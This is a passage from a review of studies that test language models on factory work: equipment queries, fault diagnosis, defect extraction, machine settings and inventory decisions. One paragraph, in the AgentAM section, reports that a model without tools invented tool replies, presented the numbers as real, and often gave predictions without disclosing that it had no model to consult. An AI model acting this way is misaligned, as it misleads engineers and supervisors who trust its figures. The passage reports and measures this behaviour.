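These scores may overstate how well the models would perform in a real plant. The same group of experts wrote the tools and the tasks, and revised or rejected any task that the tools couldn't solve. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would notice that it lacks a tool it needs. A few battery tasks came close to testing this by requiring a cost comparison without providing a budget, and both Claude models failed them.

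The way a plant stores its data also affects how accurately a model answers questions about it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, used 139 maintenance questions about cooling equipment from an IBM benchmark. GPT-4's published score was 65 percent when it had to interpret records from documents and data files. Its errors included invented equipment numbers and miscounted events. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the same information into a graph database, which stores the links between items such as machines, sensors and faults. GPT-4 then wrote queries and the database did the counting, which raised the score to 82 or 83 percent.

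The comparison calls for some caution because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the database. The gain is still plausible, since ordinary software counts and matches records exactly. Prewritten programs with no language model scored 99 percent, but the researchers had designed them around the benchmark's questions. A plant that regularly asks the same questions could also write programs for them and use the model only for questions it didn't anticipate.

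A model trained in a plant's field is not necessarily better at querying the plant's records. In the drug-plant test by Bhetwal and colleagues, the medical model Meditron 7B produced no acceptable query for any of the 60 questions. The database description was too long for the model. Given a shorter description and 30 of the questions, it wrote 28 queries, but all of them failed the checks, some because they named tables that did not exist.

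### Finding a cause from sensor readings

A supervisor's next question is often why something went wrong. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz tested this in *TraceBench* (August 2026) with simulations of simple mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball. In some runs, one property, such as gravity or the ball's bounciness, changed partway through. The agent received the measurements and had to name the property that had changed, if any.

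| Model | Low noise | Four times the noise |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 93% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29% | 30% |

Guessing would have scored about 19 percent. The agents in the table had a description of the system and a few solved examples. Removing the description, including the names of the measurements, cut gpt-5.5's score at high noise from 83 to 51 percent. Removing the solved examples raised the score slightly. This suggests that, in a plant, a description of how the machine works helps the agent more than a few old fault records, at least when the description is accurate and complete.

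Some agents had to write a reusable program instead of answering directly. At high noise, gpt-5.5's programs were right for 73 percent of the measurements the model could examine while writing them, but for only 55 percent of new ones. An engineer who asks an agent for a fault-detection script should therefore test the script on data the agent has not seen.

Real faults are usually more complicated than a single change in one property, drawn from a known list of possibilities. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, tested models on a simulated espresso machine, a task a little closer to repair work. An agent saw readings from eight sensors and named a fault. If it was wrong, it could take an action (such as descaling the machine), read one sensor again and make another guess, for up to ten turns. Of 12 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro got more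 than 60 percent right on the first guess.

General ability did not reliably predict the results. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked highest of the 12 models on a general index but needed 2.26 turns on average, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 1.74. Patel and colleagues report a similar problem in a 149-team contest for industrial agents. On the part that required carrying out tasks, the public ranking did not predict the ranking on hidden tasks. Only 13 teams had scores on both, so the evidence is weak, but a plant would still do better to test models on its own questions than to choose the top-ranked one.

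The three weakest models in the espresso test, all open models from Nvidia's Nemotron series, often ran out of turns. A guesser who crossed off each wrong answer would never run out, so the models seemed to be losing track of what they had tried. When McCabe and colleagues added a list of the faults already tried and those remaining, fewer than 8 percent of runs ended this way. The largest of the three then did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5. As with gpt-4.1 and the welds, the apparently poor diagnosis was partly due to errors in record-keeping, a task that ordinary software can do for the model.

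Models whose first diagnosis varied between runs needed 4.85 turns on average, about the same as guessing and crossing off wrong answers, while those whose first diagnosis was consistent needed 2.46. Two different diagnoses therefore give a supervisor good reason to check before the technician replaces a part, since nobody in a plant will say beforehand that the diagnosis is wrong. A supervisor learns little from getting the same answer twice, however, as the industrial knowledge test showed.

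### Automatic checks on an assistant's text

Exact grading doesn't work for an assistant that writes a paragraph of advice, so some researchers use software to judge the text. *A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026), from the proceedings of a manufacturing seminar published by Purdue University, proposes such a check for assistants that monitor computer-controlled machine tools. The check converts sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares the machine's observed condition with the assistant's recommendation, and labels each sentence as consistent, contradictory or borderline. If the sensors show rising vibration and the assistant recommends carrying on as normal, the check should flag the mismatch.

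The study found that the method could reveal inconsistencies that are easy to overlook. However, the study used example sentences written for the purpose, so it doesn't establish how often the method would catch a bad recommendation on a working machine. The method would probably miss gpt-4.1's error in the welding test, because a statement about weld 12798 doesn't contradict a reading from weld 12970.

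Scores can also depend on which automatic judge a plant uses. Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *FactoryLLM*, asked three open models 30 maintenance questions about a factory vehicle and its control software. Each answer required information from two manuals. One judging method rated how well the manuals supported the answers at 0.88 to 0.95 out of 1, while a stricter one that examined individual claims gave 0.62 to 0.72. There were no reference answers, so neither score shows whether the advice would have worked.

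### Extracting defect records from text

Some of the most important quality data is in free text, such as warranty claims and customer complaints. A language model can turn each complaint into a row in a table, with columns for the product, the fault and the repair. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measured how accurately two small models do this. Several of the researchers had tested ChatGPT on control charts in 2023.

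The models, gemma4:e2b and gpt-5.4-nano, extracted the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years from 30 vehicle recall notices. Four reviewers each compared all 180 extracted fields with the notices, without knowing which model had produced which field. Of their 720 ratings, 710, or 98.6 percent, were "fully correct".

One disputed extraction accounts for four of the ten lower ratings. A notice from the truck maker PACCAR named the brands Peterbilt and Kenworth but referred readers to another document for the list of models. The language model gpt-5.4-nano left the vehicle model field empty. Three reviewers rated this incorrect and the fourth rated it mostly correct. Leaving the field empty was defensible, because a brand is not a vehicle model. The problem was how the field was defined, as it is when two departments calculate yield differently.

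Megahed and colleagues recommend treating the model, instructions and field definitions together as a measurement system. Before trusting a new gauge, a quality engineer checks that it gives the true value, gives the same value when someone measures the part again, and matches other gauges. The equivalent checks for a model are that the extracted text matches the source, and that a repeat run and another model each give the same result. The recall experiment formally tested only the match with the source.

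Copying a manufacturer's name is also easier than deciding what kind of fault a complaint describes. The researchers ran a separate system that summarises and classifies research papers, and asked authors to rate the results for their own work. All the summaries were correct or mostly correct, but for papers on reliability engineering, only 43 percent of the data-type labels were. That figure comes from just 14 papers, some of which did not fit any of the available categories.

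Replacing the model can change the labels too. Two newer OpenAI models, given identical instructions, chose the same main label for 74 to 98 percent of 125 papers, depending on the field. If a plant switched models in June, its count of complaints about warping could rise in July with no change in the parts. The researchers advise relabeling a sample of old documents after any switch and recording which model produced each row.

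The researchers now have two models classify each paper separately and send disagreements to a larger model. They also turned the authors' corrections into 17 automatic tests. The combined system passed all 17, while each language model alone failed one. A plant could build similar tests from complaints its engineers have already classified, including some that don't state a cause. The correct entry for those is "unknown", and a model that fills in a likely cause would record a fault that nobody observed.

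## Recommended machine settings compared with measured or simulated results

When a language model recommends a cutting speed, temperature or pressure that a plant has never used, it has to rely on general knowledge or on a tool that predicts the result. Most researchers check such recommendations against a handbook, a predictor fitted to earlier data, or a simulation, without making any parts, so a setting can pass the check and still produce scrap.

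### Handbook values for drilling, tapping and milling

The simplest check is to compare the model's number with one in a technical document. Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, did this with seven models. They asked for the cutting speed for drilling 4140, a common alloy steel, and for tapping aluminium (cutting a screw thread inside a hole). For milling brass with a cutter between half an inch and an inch wide, they asked for the chip load, which normally means the thickness of metal each tooth of the cutter removes.

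| Source of the setting | Drilling steel (feet per minute) | Tapping aluminium (feet per minute) | Milling brass (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical document | 90 | 100 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50–300 | 50–150 | 0.002–0.008 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70–120 | 30–75 | 0.001–0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40–60 | 50–200 | 0.003–0.010 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–100 | 100–300 | 0.002–0.008 |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven models on related multiple-choice questions, gave cutting speeds of 70 to 100 feet per minute for drilling and 75 to 150 for tapping. Ranges this wide are little help to an operator who must enter a single speed. By Taylor's equation (with n at 0.125), a high-speed steel drill run at the top of the 50 to 100 range would last 1/256 as long as one run at the bottom. Some of the ranges also do not include the document's value.

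Hoang and colleagues then connected the models to a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between items. GPT-4o had built it from nine documents on computer-controlled machining, one paragraph at a time. For each question, software found the facts closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt. The models then converged on the document's values. The graph also corrected their answers about standard drill sizes. A size 82 drill is 0.0125 inches across, but none of the seven models gave that figure without the graph. Llama 3.2 3B gave 0.820 inches, apparently by turning the size number into a measurement.

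A single number is clearly better for a drill size, but a wide range may be more justified for a cutting speed, since the question specified neither the drill's material nor the hardness of the steel. GPT-4o's range was for soft steel and a high-speed steel drill, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's lower range was for hardened steel. With the graph, both models recommended 90 without stating any such conditions.

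The brass question also has a problem with units. The document gives 0.004 inches per revolution, but most of the models had answered in inches per tooth. On a four-tooth cutter, 0.004 inches per tooth is 0.016 inches per revolution, so a machinist who confused the two would feed the cutter four times too fast or too slowly. The models that used the graph copied both the number and the unit from the document.

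The graph improved the models' accuracy on numerical questions but did not make them generally reliable. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about machining values rose from 37 to 58 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 43 to 63 percent. Both still got about four in ten wrong, although GPT-4o had written the questions from the same documents that went into the graph. Newer models may recall more values, but the experiment would still only measure agreement with a document, because nobody tested the values by cutting metal.

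### A 3D-printing method that evaluates each proposal

A handbook gives the same speed for every part, but in 3D printing the right settings depend on the shape. The printer melts plastic and lays it down in layers, and settings that suit a flat bracket can ruin a tall, thin tower. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI*, built a method in which a language model suggests improvements and a separate program, the evaluator, judges the result before anything is printed. It works in four steps:

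1. The evaluator runs the printer's planning software on a candidate set of settings and examines the path that the nozzle would take. It vetoes the candidate if the print would probably fail, for example because an overhang would collapse or the part would come loose from the printing surface. Otherwise it returns a score and a list of likely defects, such as weak bonding between layers or stray threads of plastic.
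2. GPT-5.2 reads the list, chooses one problem to fix and proposes one or two changes from a fixed menu, such as adding outer walls or supports.
3. Another module translates the proposal into mathematics. It marks down candidates that contradict the proposal and limits the next change to the settings that GPT-5.2 named.
4. An optimiser, which has fitted a statistical model to all the scores so far, picks the next candidate and sends it to the evaluator.

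The method starts with 16 candidates and repeats the cycle 40 times for each part. The evaluator's score, for which lower is better, is:

Score = 0.8 × quality penalty + 0.1 × time term + 0.1 × cost term

Samani and Atkeson compared the method with simpler ways of choosing settings for 100 parts from an online collection. ChatGPT and Gemini each received the part's shape, the printer's default settings and the same priorities, and proposed one set of settings.

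| Source of the settings | Median score | Share of parts with the best score | Share flagged as likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer's defaults | 0.37 | 0% | 6% |
| Defaults, with the part turned to need less support | 0.26 | 3% | 9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking | 0.25 | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.21 | 4% | 15% |
| Optimiser without a language model | 0.24 | 7% | 0% |
| Optimiser guided by GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 78% | 0% |

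The chatbots' settings had a better median score than the printer's defaults. But they were more than twice as likely to fail as the defaults with the part in its original position, even after the researchers applied the fixes that the planning software suggested. A novice who mainly wanted a usable part might have done better to keep the defaults.

The optimiser produced no likely failures with or without GPT-5.2, so it was the evaluator that removed them. GPT-5.2 improved the search. In a separate comparison, optimisation guided by a language model beat the unguided version on 92 percent of parts. The choice of language model mattered much less, as guidance from Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, was nearly as good.

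The size of the advantage over the chatbots is harder to judge. The same evaluator guided the search and marked the results, and it scored 56 candidates for each run of the method, while the chatbots had one attempt and saw no scores. If the evaluator's scores don't reflect print quality, the method will optimise for the wrong thing. Samani and Atkeson set its thresholds using three parts they had designed by hand, and they acknowledge that no accepted measure of overall print quality exists. The experiment also did not test an intermediate option, in which ChatGPT receives the evaluator's feedback and tries again.

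### Predictors for moulding and laser printing

In other systems, the settings come from separate models rather than from the language model. *IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for injection moulding that passes requests for settings to two other models, both based on production data. The worker supplies the temperature and humidity of the factory and the machine. A diffusion model, a type of generative AI better known for making images, then produces 64 candidate sets of settings. Each set contains three injection speeds, three pressures, three positions and a hold time. A conventional machine-learning model estimates each candidate's chance of producing a defect-free part, and the assistant reports the candidate with the highest chance.

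Any accuracy in the numbers therefore comes from the generator, the predictor and the plant's data. The language model interprets the worker's request, prompts the worker for missing inputs, chooses which tool to call and explains the result. These tasks are hard enough that GPT-3.5-turbo often chose the wrong tool, and experts rated its answers lower than GPT-4o's.

Experts marked 160 answers from each version of the assistant for relevance and correctness on a ten-point scale. The GPT-4o version averaged 9.2 on tasks that combined recommended settings with the troubleshooting table. Lee and colleagues report that separate experiments checked whether the generator's settings gave good products. The test of the assistant itself did not include a count of good and bad mouldings, so it can't show how much scrap a plant would save by following the advice. GPT-4o also marked the answers, but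 its marks for the GPT-4o version had a correlation of −0.14 with the experts', so it is useless as a cheaper judge.

In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) tested a system that recommends settings for laser powder bed fusion, which builds metal parts by melting thin layers of powder with a laser. They measured the system's predictor and language model separately. If the laser is too powerful or moves too slowly, the pool of melted metal becomes deep and narrow and can trap gas. If it is too weak or moves too fast, the pool is too shallow to bond with the layer below. At settings between these extremes, a pool that grows too long can break up into beads.

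The predictor is a set of formulas that use the laser's power and speed to estimate the size of the melt pool and how much metal it spits out. The researchers had fitted these formulas to 279 simulated tracks of one type of stainless steel. They then used fixed rules to classify each pool as good or as one of the three kinds of defect. For example, a pool shallower than the powder layer counts as a failure to bond. Classes based on the formulas matched those based on the simulation for 94.3 percent of tracks, or 93.4 percent when the formulas were tested on tracks left out of the fitting.

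The rules supplied the answers on both sides of the comparison, so a bad rule would not lower the score, and the figure does not measure the accuracy of defect detection. The threshold for a pool that is too deep and narrow is especially doubtful. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani varied it within a range that other studies support, the share of settings classified as good ranged from 6 to 29 percent, while the agreement stayed above 90 percent. They say the threshold must be calibrated against real builds before a plant uses the recommendations.

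An optimiser can make such uncertainty worse by choosing settings close to a limit. When asked for the least spatter, the first version of AgentAM often chose a melt pool barely deep enough to bond. A second version kept a margin from every threshold, which increased the predicted spatter by a median of 36 percent. With power and speed drifting by about 2 percent, the margin raised the median chance of staying in the good region from 94 to 100 percent, or from 72 to 91 percent when the formulas' own errors were included. A moulding shop could apply the same idea by not running at the shortest cycle that happened to pass a trial.

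The language model, Claude Opus 4.5, handled the tools well in October 2026, when it answered 145 requests five times each. For prediction requests, it passed the intended power and speed to the tool in 98.5 percent of runs, including when the user wrote "a bit under a meter per second". Every spatter value and defect class that the researchers could check matched the tool's output, and all 65 of the model's recommendations for achievable requests met the stated limits.

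Without the tools, the same language model wrote out a fake tool request in 80 percent of runs, and in some of these it also invented the tool's reply and reported the numbers as real. Its instructions to use tools for every quantitative answer may have encouraged this. But under a neutral prompt, 90 percent of its answers to requests for predictions or settings still gave a number or a verdict without mentioning that it had no model to consult. When explicitly instructed to disclose this, it did so in 80 percent of cases, but most of those answers still gave estimates.

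A supervisor might not notice if the connection to the predictor failed, because the advice would look much the same. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani added a filter that blocks numerical answers when no tool has returned a result. It caught every fake tool request, but at most 62 percent of the unsupported answers under the neutral prompt. Showing the tool's output next to the recommendation would be a simpler safeguard.

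### Simulated machining and trial welds

A simulation can check a complete machining program before anyone puts metal in the machine. In *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (Šket, Potočnik and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote programs to mill and drill a cube with 150 mm sides.

GPT-3.5's program drove the tool into the block and left the top surface unfinished, while GPT-4o's produced the right shape. The researchers had supplied the tools, feed rates and cutting speeds themselves, so the result shows that GPT-4o could write the instructions, not that it could choose the settings. A simulation of the shape also leaves out tool wear and surface finish.

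*Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) directly tested language models' choice of settings. Spot welding clamps metal sheets together and passes a current through them. Too little current makes a weak joint, and too much makes molten metal spray out. Engineers normally find the acceptable combinations of current and welding time by making trial welds, which they must repeat when the material or equipment changes.

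The researchers built a virtual laboratory from the results of four published welding studies, covering 11 sets of conditions. Gemma (a 12-billion-parameter open model), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 each received a description of the materials and equipment and recommended a welding current and time. Each model made 33 recommendations without seeing any trial results, and no more than a third of any model's recommendations fell within the acceptable region. Access to a collection of welding papers did not raise the best result above a third.

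The models did far better when they could learn from trials. In this version, the model ran 30 trial welds, using each result to update its estimate of the acceptable region and choose the next trial. Yang and colleagues scored the estimate by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true ranges of current by the total range they covered. If the true range were 8 to 10 kiloamperes and the prediction 8.5 to 10.5, the score would be 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6.

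| Method | Score before any trials | Score after 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian statistical method | – | 0.87 |
| Reinforcement learning with a neural network | – | 0.77 |

Claude's estimate was the worst before the trials but the best after them, so a model's first guess was a poor guide to its usefulness. Its narrow lead over the Bayesian method may come from extra information, because the language models were usually given the strength or size of each weld, while the statistical methods were given only whether it was too weak, acceptable or overheated. When Claude and the Bayesian method interpreted the same trials, the Bayesian method did slightly better, at 0.87 against 0.85. A plant that already has a good statistical method therefore has little reason to replace it, but one without a statistician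 could get similar results from a general-purpose model.

The virtual laboratory also makes the task a little too easy. It estimates results between the measured points and treats the boundary between good and bad welds as sharp, but two real welds made with identical settings near that boundary can turn out differently.

Older evidence on learning from trials is much less favourable. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had language models choose experiments in genetics and chemistry, then replaced the true results with shuffled ones. The models did no worse, so they had not been using the results. Conventional methods consistently beat them. Claude could not have improved from 0.13 to 0.90 without using the results of its trials, so not all models have this weakness. Claude may have done better because it is a newer model or because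 its task was simpler, since the spot weld had only two settings to adjust.

Results from chemical engineering are mixed too. *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025) reports that language models needed 26 steps to maximise a process's yield, compared with 81 for a conventional solver. The solver did slightly better at minimising cost.

### Tests on physical parts

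Few studies in this area test model output on real parts. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set, with 200 plastic parts printed on two kinds of 3D printer and each inspected by eye. The models read the printer's program and predicted whether the part would be good or have one of four defects, such as warping. They did not propose the settings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was right for 59.5 percent of the parts. Accuracy rose to 87.5 percent when GPT-5.4-mini extracted the settings from the program, Gemini collected the recommended ranges from the manuals, ordinary code calculated how far each setting was out of range, and Gemini made the final judgement.

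Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test, the best combination of models passed only four of eight good parts. Good parts made up a fifth of the collection, but in a working plant they would be the great majority. If 95 of 100 new programs were sound, and the system flagged half of those and all five bad ones, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

The collection also includes good parts made with settings outside the handbook's recommended ranges, which worked because one setting offset the effect of another. Checking settings against the handbook would therefore reject some that work. A model that always recommended the handbook's values would usually be safe, but it would miss these combinations.

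Samani and Atkeson also printed some of their parts, and the photographs support the evaluator's judgement. On one part, an overhang curled because ChatGPT's settings left it unsupported, while the guided method added a support. On another, ChatGPT's settings left threads of plastic between two posts. These are a few chosen examples, so they can't confirm the failure rate of 15 percent. One of the few mechanical tests is in LLM-3D Print, a study in which language models detected and corrected defects during printing. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (Pak and Barati Farimani, 2026) reports that compression tests showed clear improvements in the parts' strength.

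### Comparisons with experienced people

Comparisons with the engineers who normally set up the machines are rarer still. The closest is in the 3D-printing study, where a human expert took over GPT-5.2's job of choosing what to fix. GPT-5.2's guidance gave the better result on 54 percent of parts and the expert's on 46 percent. The expert had to choose from the same menu of changes and use the same optimiser, so the comparison tests one step more than it tests an engineer's skill. In practice, an engineer might redesign the part or print and inspect a sample.

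People did better than a language model in a search for a chemical catalyst. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, describes an earlier project in which a team of specialists and a language model each had 160 experiments to find a good formulation. The specialists tried a wider variety and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. The model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The search involved 25 variables, compared with two in the welding study. Choosing settings for a moulding machine, which has many speeds, pressures and temperatures, may be more like the catalyst search. But two runs in a different field are weak evidence of how a current model would compare with a good moulding engineer.

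### Speed and defects in the same test

None of these studies made parts at two production speeds and counted the defects at each, which is the comparison the moulding supervisor needs. The closest is a series of predictions from AgentAM. With the laser at 300 watts, it classified speeds from 431 to 687 mm a second as good. It predicted that the melt pool would be too deep at 405 and below. At 713, 4 percent faster than the top of the good range, it predicted that the melted metal would break into beads, and above 841 that the layers would not bond. An engineer could use these predictions to choose speeds for a trial, but they come from the same uncalibrated thresholds as the rest of the system.

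The 3D-printing score includes production time but gives it little weight. The time term is the print time divided by the sum of the print time and a reference time. Halving the print time from the reference value lowers the term from 0.50 to 0.33 and the score by about 0.017. An increase of 0.02 in the quality penalty would cancel that reduction. A print farm with a queue of orders might give time much more weight, and the settings that won on 78 percent of parts might not win under that weighting.

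IM-Chat couldn't answer the question about a 27-second cycle. Its ten recommended values include the hold time, during which the machine keeps pressing plastic into the mould, but not the cooling time, which would probably have to be three seconds shorter. It also ranks candidate settings only by their chance of producing a defect-free part, so a setting with almost the same defect rate would not rank higher for being faster.

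## Simulated operations decisions and pressure to hit targets

In a simulation, the researcher sets the demand and the costs, and can therefore calculate the best decision, or at least a very good one, and measure how much less profit the model's decision earns. Most of these simulations are about how much stock to hold, which is quite different from the supervisor's choice of a cycle time. But in both decisions, a mistake in one direction costs more than a mistake in the other, and chance affects the outcome.

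### How much to make when demand is uncertain

The simplest case is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose the moulding shop makes a single batch of covers for a promotion. Each cover costs $3 to make and sells for $12, and leftovers are worthless. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000.

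A cover too few loses $9 of profit, and a cover too many wastes $3. The best batch is large enough to meet demand with a probability equal to the critical ratio:

Critical ratio = cost of one too few ÷ (cost of one too few + cost of one too many) = 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.75

The shop should therefore make 750. At that point the next cover has a 25 percent chance of earning $9 and a 75 percent chance of wasting $3, so the expected gain equals the expected loss. If each cover cost $9 to make, the ratio would be 0.25 and the best batch would be 250.

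| Batch | Expected profit at $3 a cover | Expected profit at $9 a cover |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $1,875 | $375 |
| 500 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 750 | $3,375 | −$1,125 |

People who play this game tend to choose a number between the best batch size and the average demand of 500. Researchers call this the pull-to-centre bias. It reduces the profit on the cheap cover by 11 percent and can eliminate the profit on the expensive one.

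Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested whether language models have the same bias. Five models each played 20 rounds, and the researchers calculated an anchor factor, α, from their choices:

Batch chosen = average demand + (1 − α) × (best batch − average demand)

An α of 0 gives the best batch and an α of 1 gives the average demand. The last two columns below apply each model's α to the $3 cover.

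| Model | α | Batch | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 750 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 649 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.70 | 575 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 500 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 406 | 21% |

DeepSeek-V3 moved away from the best batch, which is worse than ignoring the costs. The paper describes GPT-4.1's bias as overcome in one place and substantial in another, but a loss of 2 percent would rarely matter. Prompting Qwen to reason slowly and reflect lowered its α to 0.255, which would cut the loss on the covers to under 1 percent.

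Doing well on this problem did not predict doing well on the beer game, in which four players run the shop, the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory in a supply chain. Each player sees only the orders from its own customer. Small changes in demand at the shop usually grow into large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Zhao and colleagues measured it by dividing the variation in orders at one stage by the variation at the stage below. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the worst ratios of the five models, at 19 and 29. A real factory with orders like that would alternate between overtime and idle machines. Letting the players see more of each other's situation cut Qwen's ratios from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11.

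In a third test, with random demand and delivery times, Qwen overstocked, holding almost seven periods' worth of demand, while DeepSeek-V3 held less than two periods' worth and ran out in 54 percent of periods. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Combining a model with a formula

Companies usually use formulas from operations research, the mathematics of business decisions, to help decide how much stock to order. A typical formula estimates demand from past sales, sets a target for the stock on hand plus the orders in transit, and calculates the order needed to reach that target.

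Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared such a formula with language models in 1,320 scenarios. They took 600 from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M and invented the demand for the rest. In a third of the scenarios, deliveries were unreliable, and each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by serving every customer without ever holding leftover stock, so nobody could reach 1. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

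| Who decides | All scenarios | Stable demand, reliable deliveries | Unreliable deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.353 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.218 |

Both combinations beat the formula alone and the model alone. Results were similar for Grok 4.1 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini gained almost nothing (0.461 with the formula's recommendation and 0.460 without it), apparently because it tended to ignore the recommendation.

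One scenario shows why the model helped. The formula recommended ordering no more of a strap top because it counted 936 units as already on their way. Gemini identified several of those shipments as long overdue, treated them as lost and counted only 390 units. With demand at about 230 a period, it overrode the formula and ordered 210. The prompt had stated that the formula could not detect lost orders, so Gemini did not have to discover that weakness itself. A plant could also make this correction without a language model by programming its ordering software to write off overdue shipments.

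In another scenario, demand varied at random around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. After three periods at 122, 121 and 145, Gemini reported a shift to a higher level of demand and forecast 145 to 150. The next five figures were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63, and Gemini then reported a downward trend. The average and standard deviation had stayed the same throughout. About 60 percent of 25-period runs include at least one value of 145 or more by chance, and a control chart with the usual limits, 25 and 175, would have given no signal. A model that reads a plant's daily scrap figures could make the same mistake after three bad days, and a well-written explanation would make the mistake easy to believe.

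The finding most relevant to the moulding decision is that Gemini barely adjusted its stock when costs changed. Baek and colleagues varied the cost of running out from equal to the cost of holding a leftover unit to 19 times as much. A good manager would hold much more stock at the higher cost. The formula went from having stock left over in 47 percent of periods to 60 percent, while Gemini alone went from 74 percent to 76, so it held plenty of stock whether or not that made sense. If models are as insensitive to the cost of a defective part that reaches a customer, their judgement about a faster cycle would barely change between a $20 complaint and a $200 one, although the cost calculation for the moulding machine reverses at about $61. This is an inference from stock decisions, as the study did not cover defects, but it is a good reason to have the model calculate the cost explicitly.

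In a classroom experiment, 69 people also played three of the H&M scenarios. Players who saw both the formula's recommendation and the model's, with its reasoning, and made the decisions themselves scored 0.534. Those who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466. When the model decided and the player could only give it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. The model and formula scored 0.482 with no person involved. People seemed to help most when they caught something the model had missed, such as a lost order. The result favours having the model advise and a person decide, though it comes from only three scenarios.

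### Writing a rule instead of making each decision

In those scenarios the model made a new judgement every period, but it can instead write a program that makes all the decisions. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on three kinds of problem: how much stock to order, which waiting job each machine should take next (queueing), and which products to offer when customers choose among them (assortment).

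For each of ten classes of problems, each model received one description, with rough ranges for the numbers, and up to an hour of computing time to try out ideas. It returned a program, which Baek ran unchanged on every test problem in the class. In all ten classes, the average result of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs was better than that of the best method in the papers that supplied the problems, or within 0.1 percent of it. For some of the smaller problems, that best method was an exact solution.

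The queueing problems most closely resemble a factory. In one class, jobs pass through a series of stations and return to each several times. The costs under GPT-5.6 Sol's program were on average 5 percent lower than those under neural networks trained separately for each line. But the lines are mathematical models that don't include scrap, rework or warped parts.

Models have improved quickly. On six simple inventory problems, the program written by GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, led to costs 30 to 79 percent higher than the best possible policy. The program written by GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight months later, came within 0.14 percent of the lowest possible cost on all six. One of GPT-5.1's queueing programs let the queue grow without limit.

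The programs are readable, and they mostly adapt known methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's stock rule amounts to:

Order = target − expected leftover stock + buffer × standard deviation of leftover stock

"Leftover stock" is what will remain just before the new order arrives. The program chooses the target and the buffer by simulating many possibilities. The last term, which makes the order larger when the forecast is less certain, is an addition to an existing rule. Adding it cut costs by about 0.4 percent.

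Some of the results are less impressive than they look. In 628 of the assortment problems, the products fell into only two groups by their appeal to customers, which makes the best selection easy to find. The model also needed a fairly specific description of the problem. When Baek asked for one program to cover every kind of queueing network, its costs on one small network were 98 percent above the minimum. Three of 100 programs from repeated requests didn't give valid results. But the stock programs still beat the standard methods on problems with new numbers, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

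A program can be as wrong as a model's judgement, but a plant can check it before relying on it. Staff can run it on last year's orders or on thousands of simulated weeks, and an engineer can read the code. A fixed rule returns the same order for the same inputs, so test results remain informative as long as conditions don't change. A model that judges each case afresh may make 99 sensible decisions and then base the hundredth on a trend that doesn't exist. However, a program handles only the situations its author anticipated, and may keep counting a lost shipment as stock until someone corrects the error.

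This suggests using a tested program for routine decisions and a model to point out when the program's assumptions have failed. The two studies can't show how much a plant would gain, because they used different models and problems, and Baek did not test models that decide period by period. The problem descriptions also supplied every fact, as the doctoral exam in operations research did. For the moulding machine, a model could write a program that calculates the cost per good part at any cycle time. Staff could check the program against shifts they have already costed, but somebody would still have to enter the defect rate at 27 seconds.

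### When a target conflicts with safety

In all the simulations so far, the only goal is to make money. Managers also give models targets that conflict with a rule or with somebody's safety, and the model must then put one ahead of the other.

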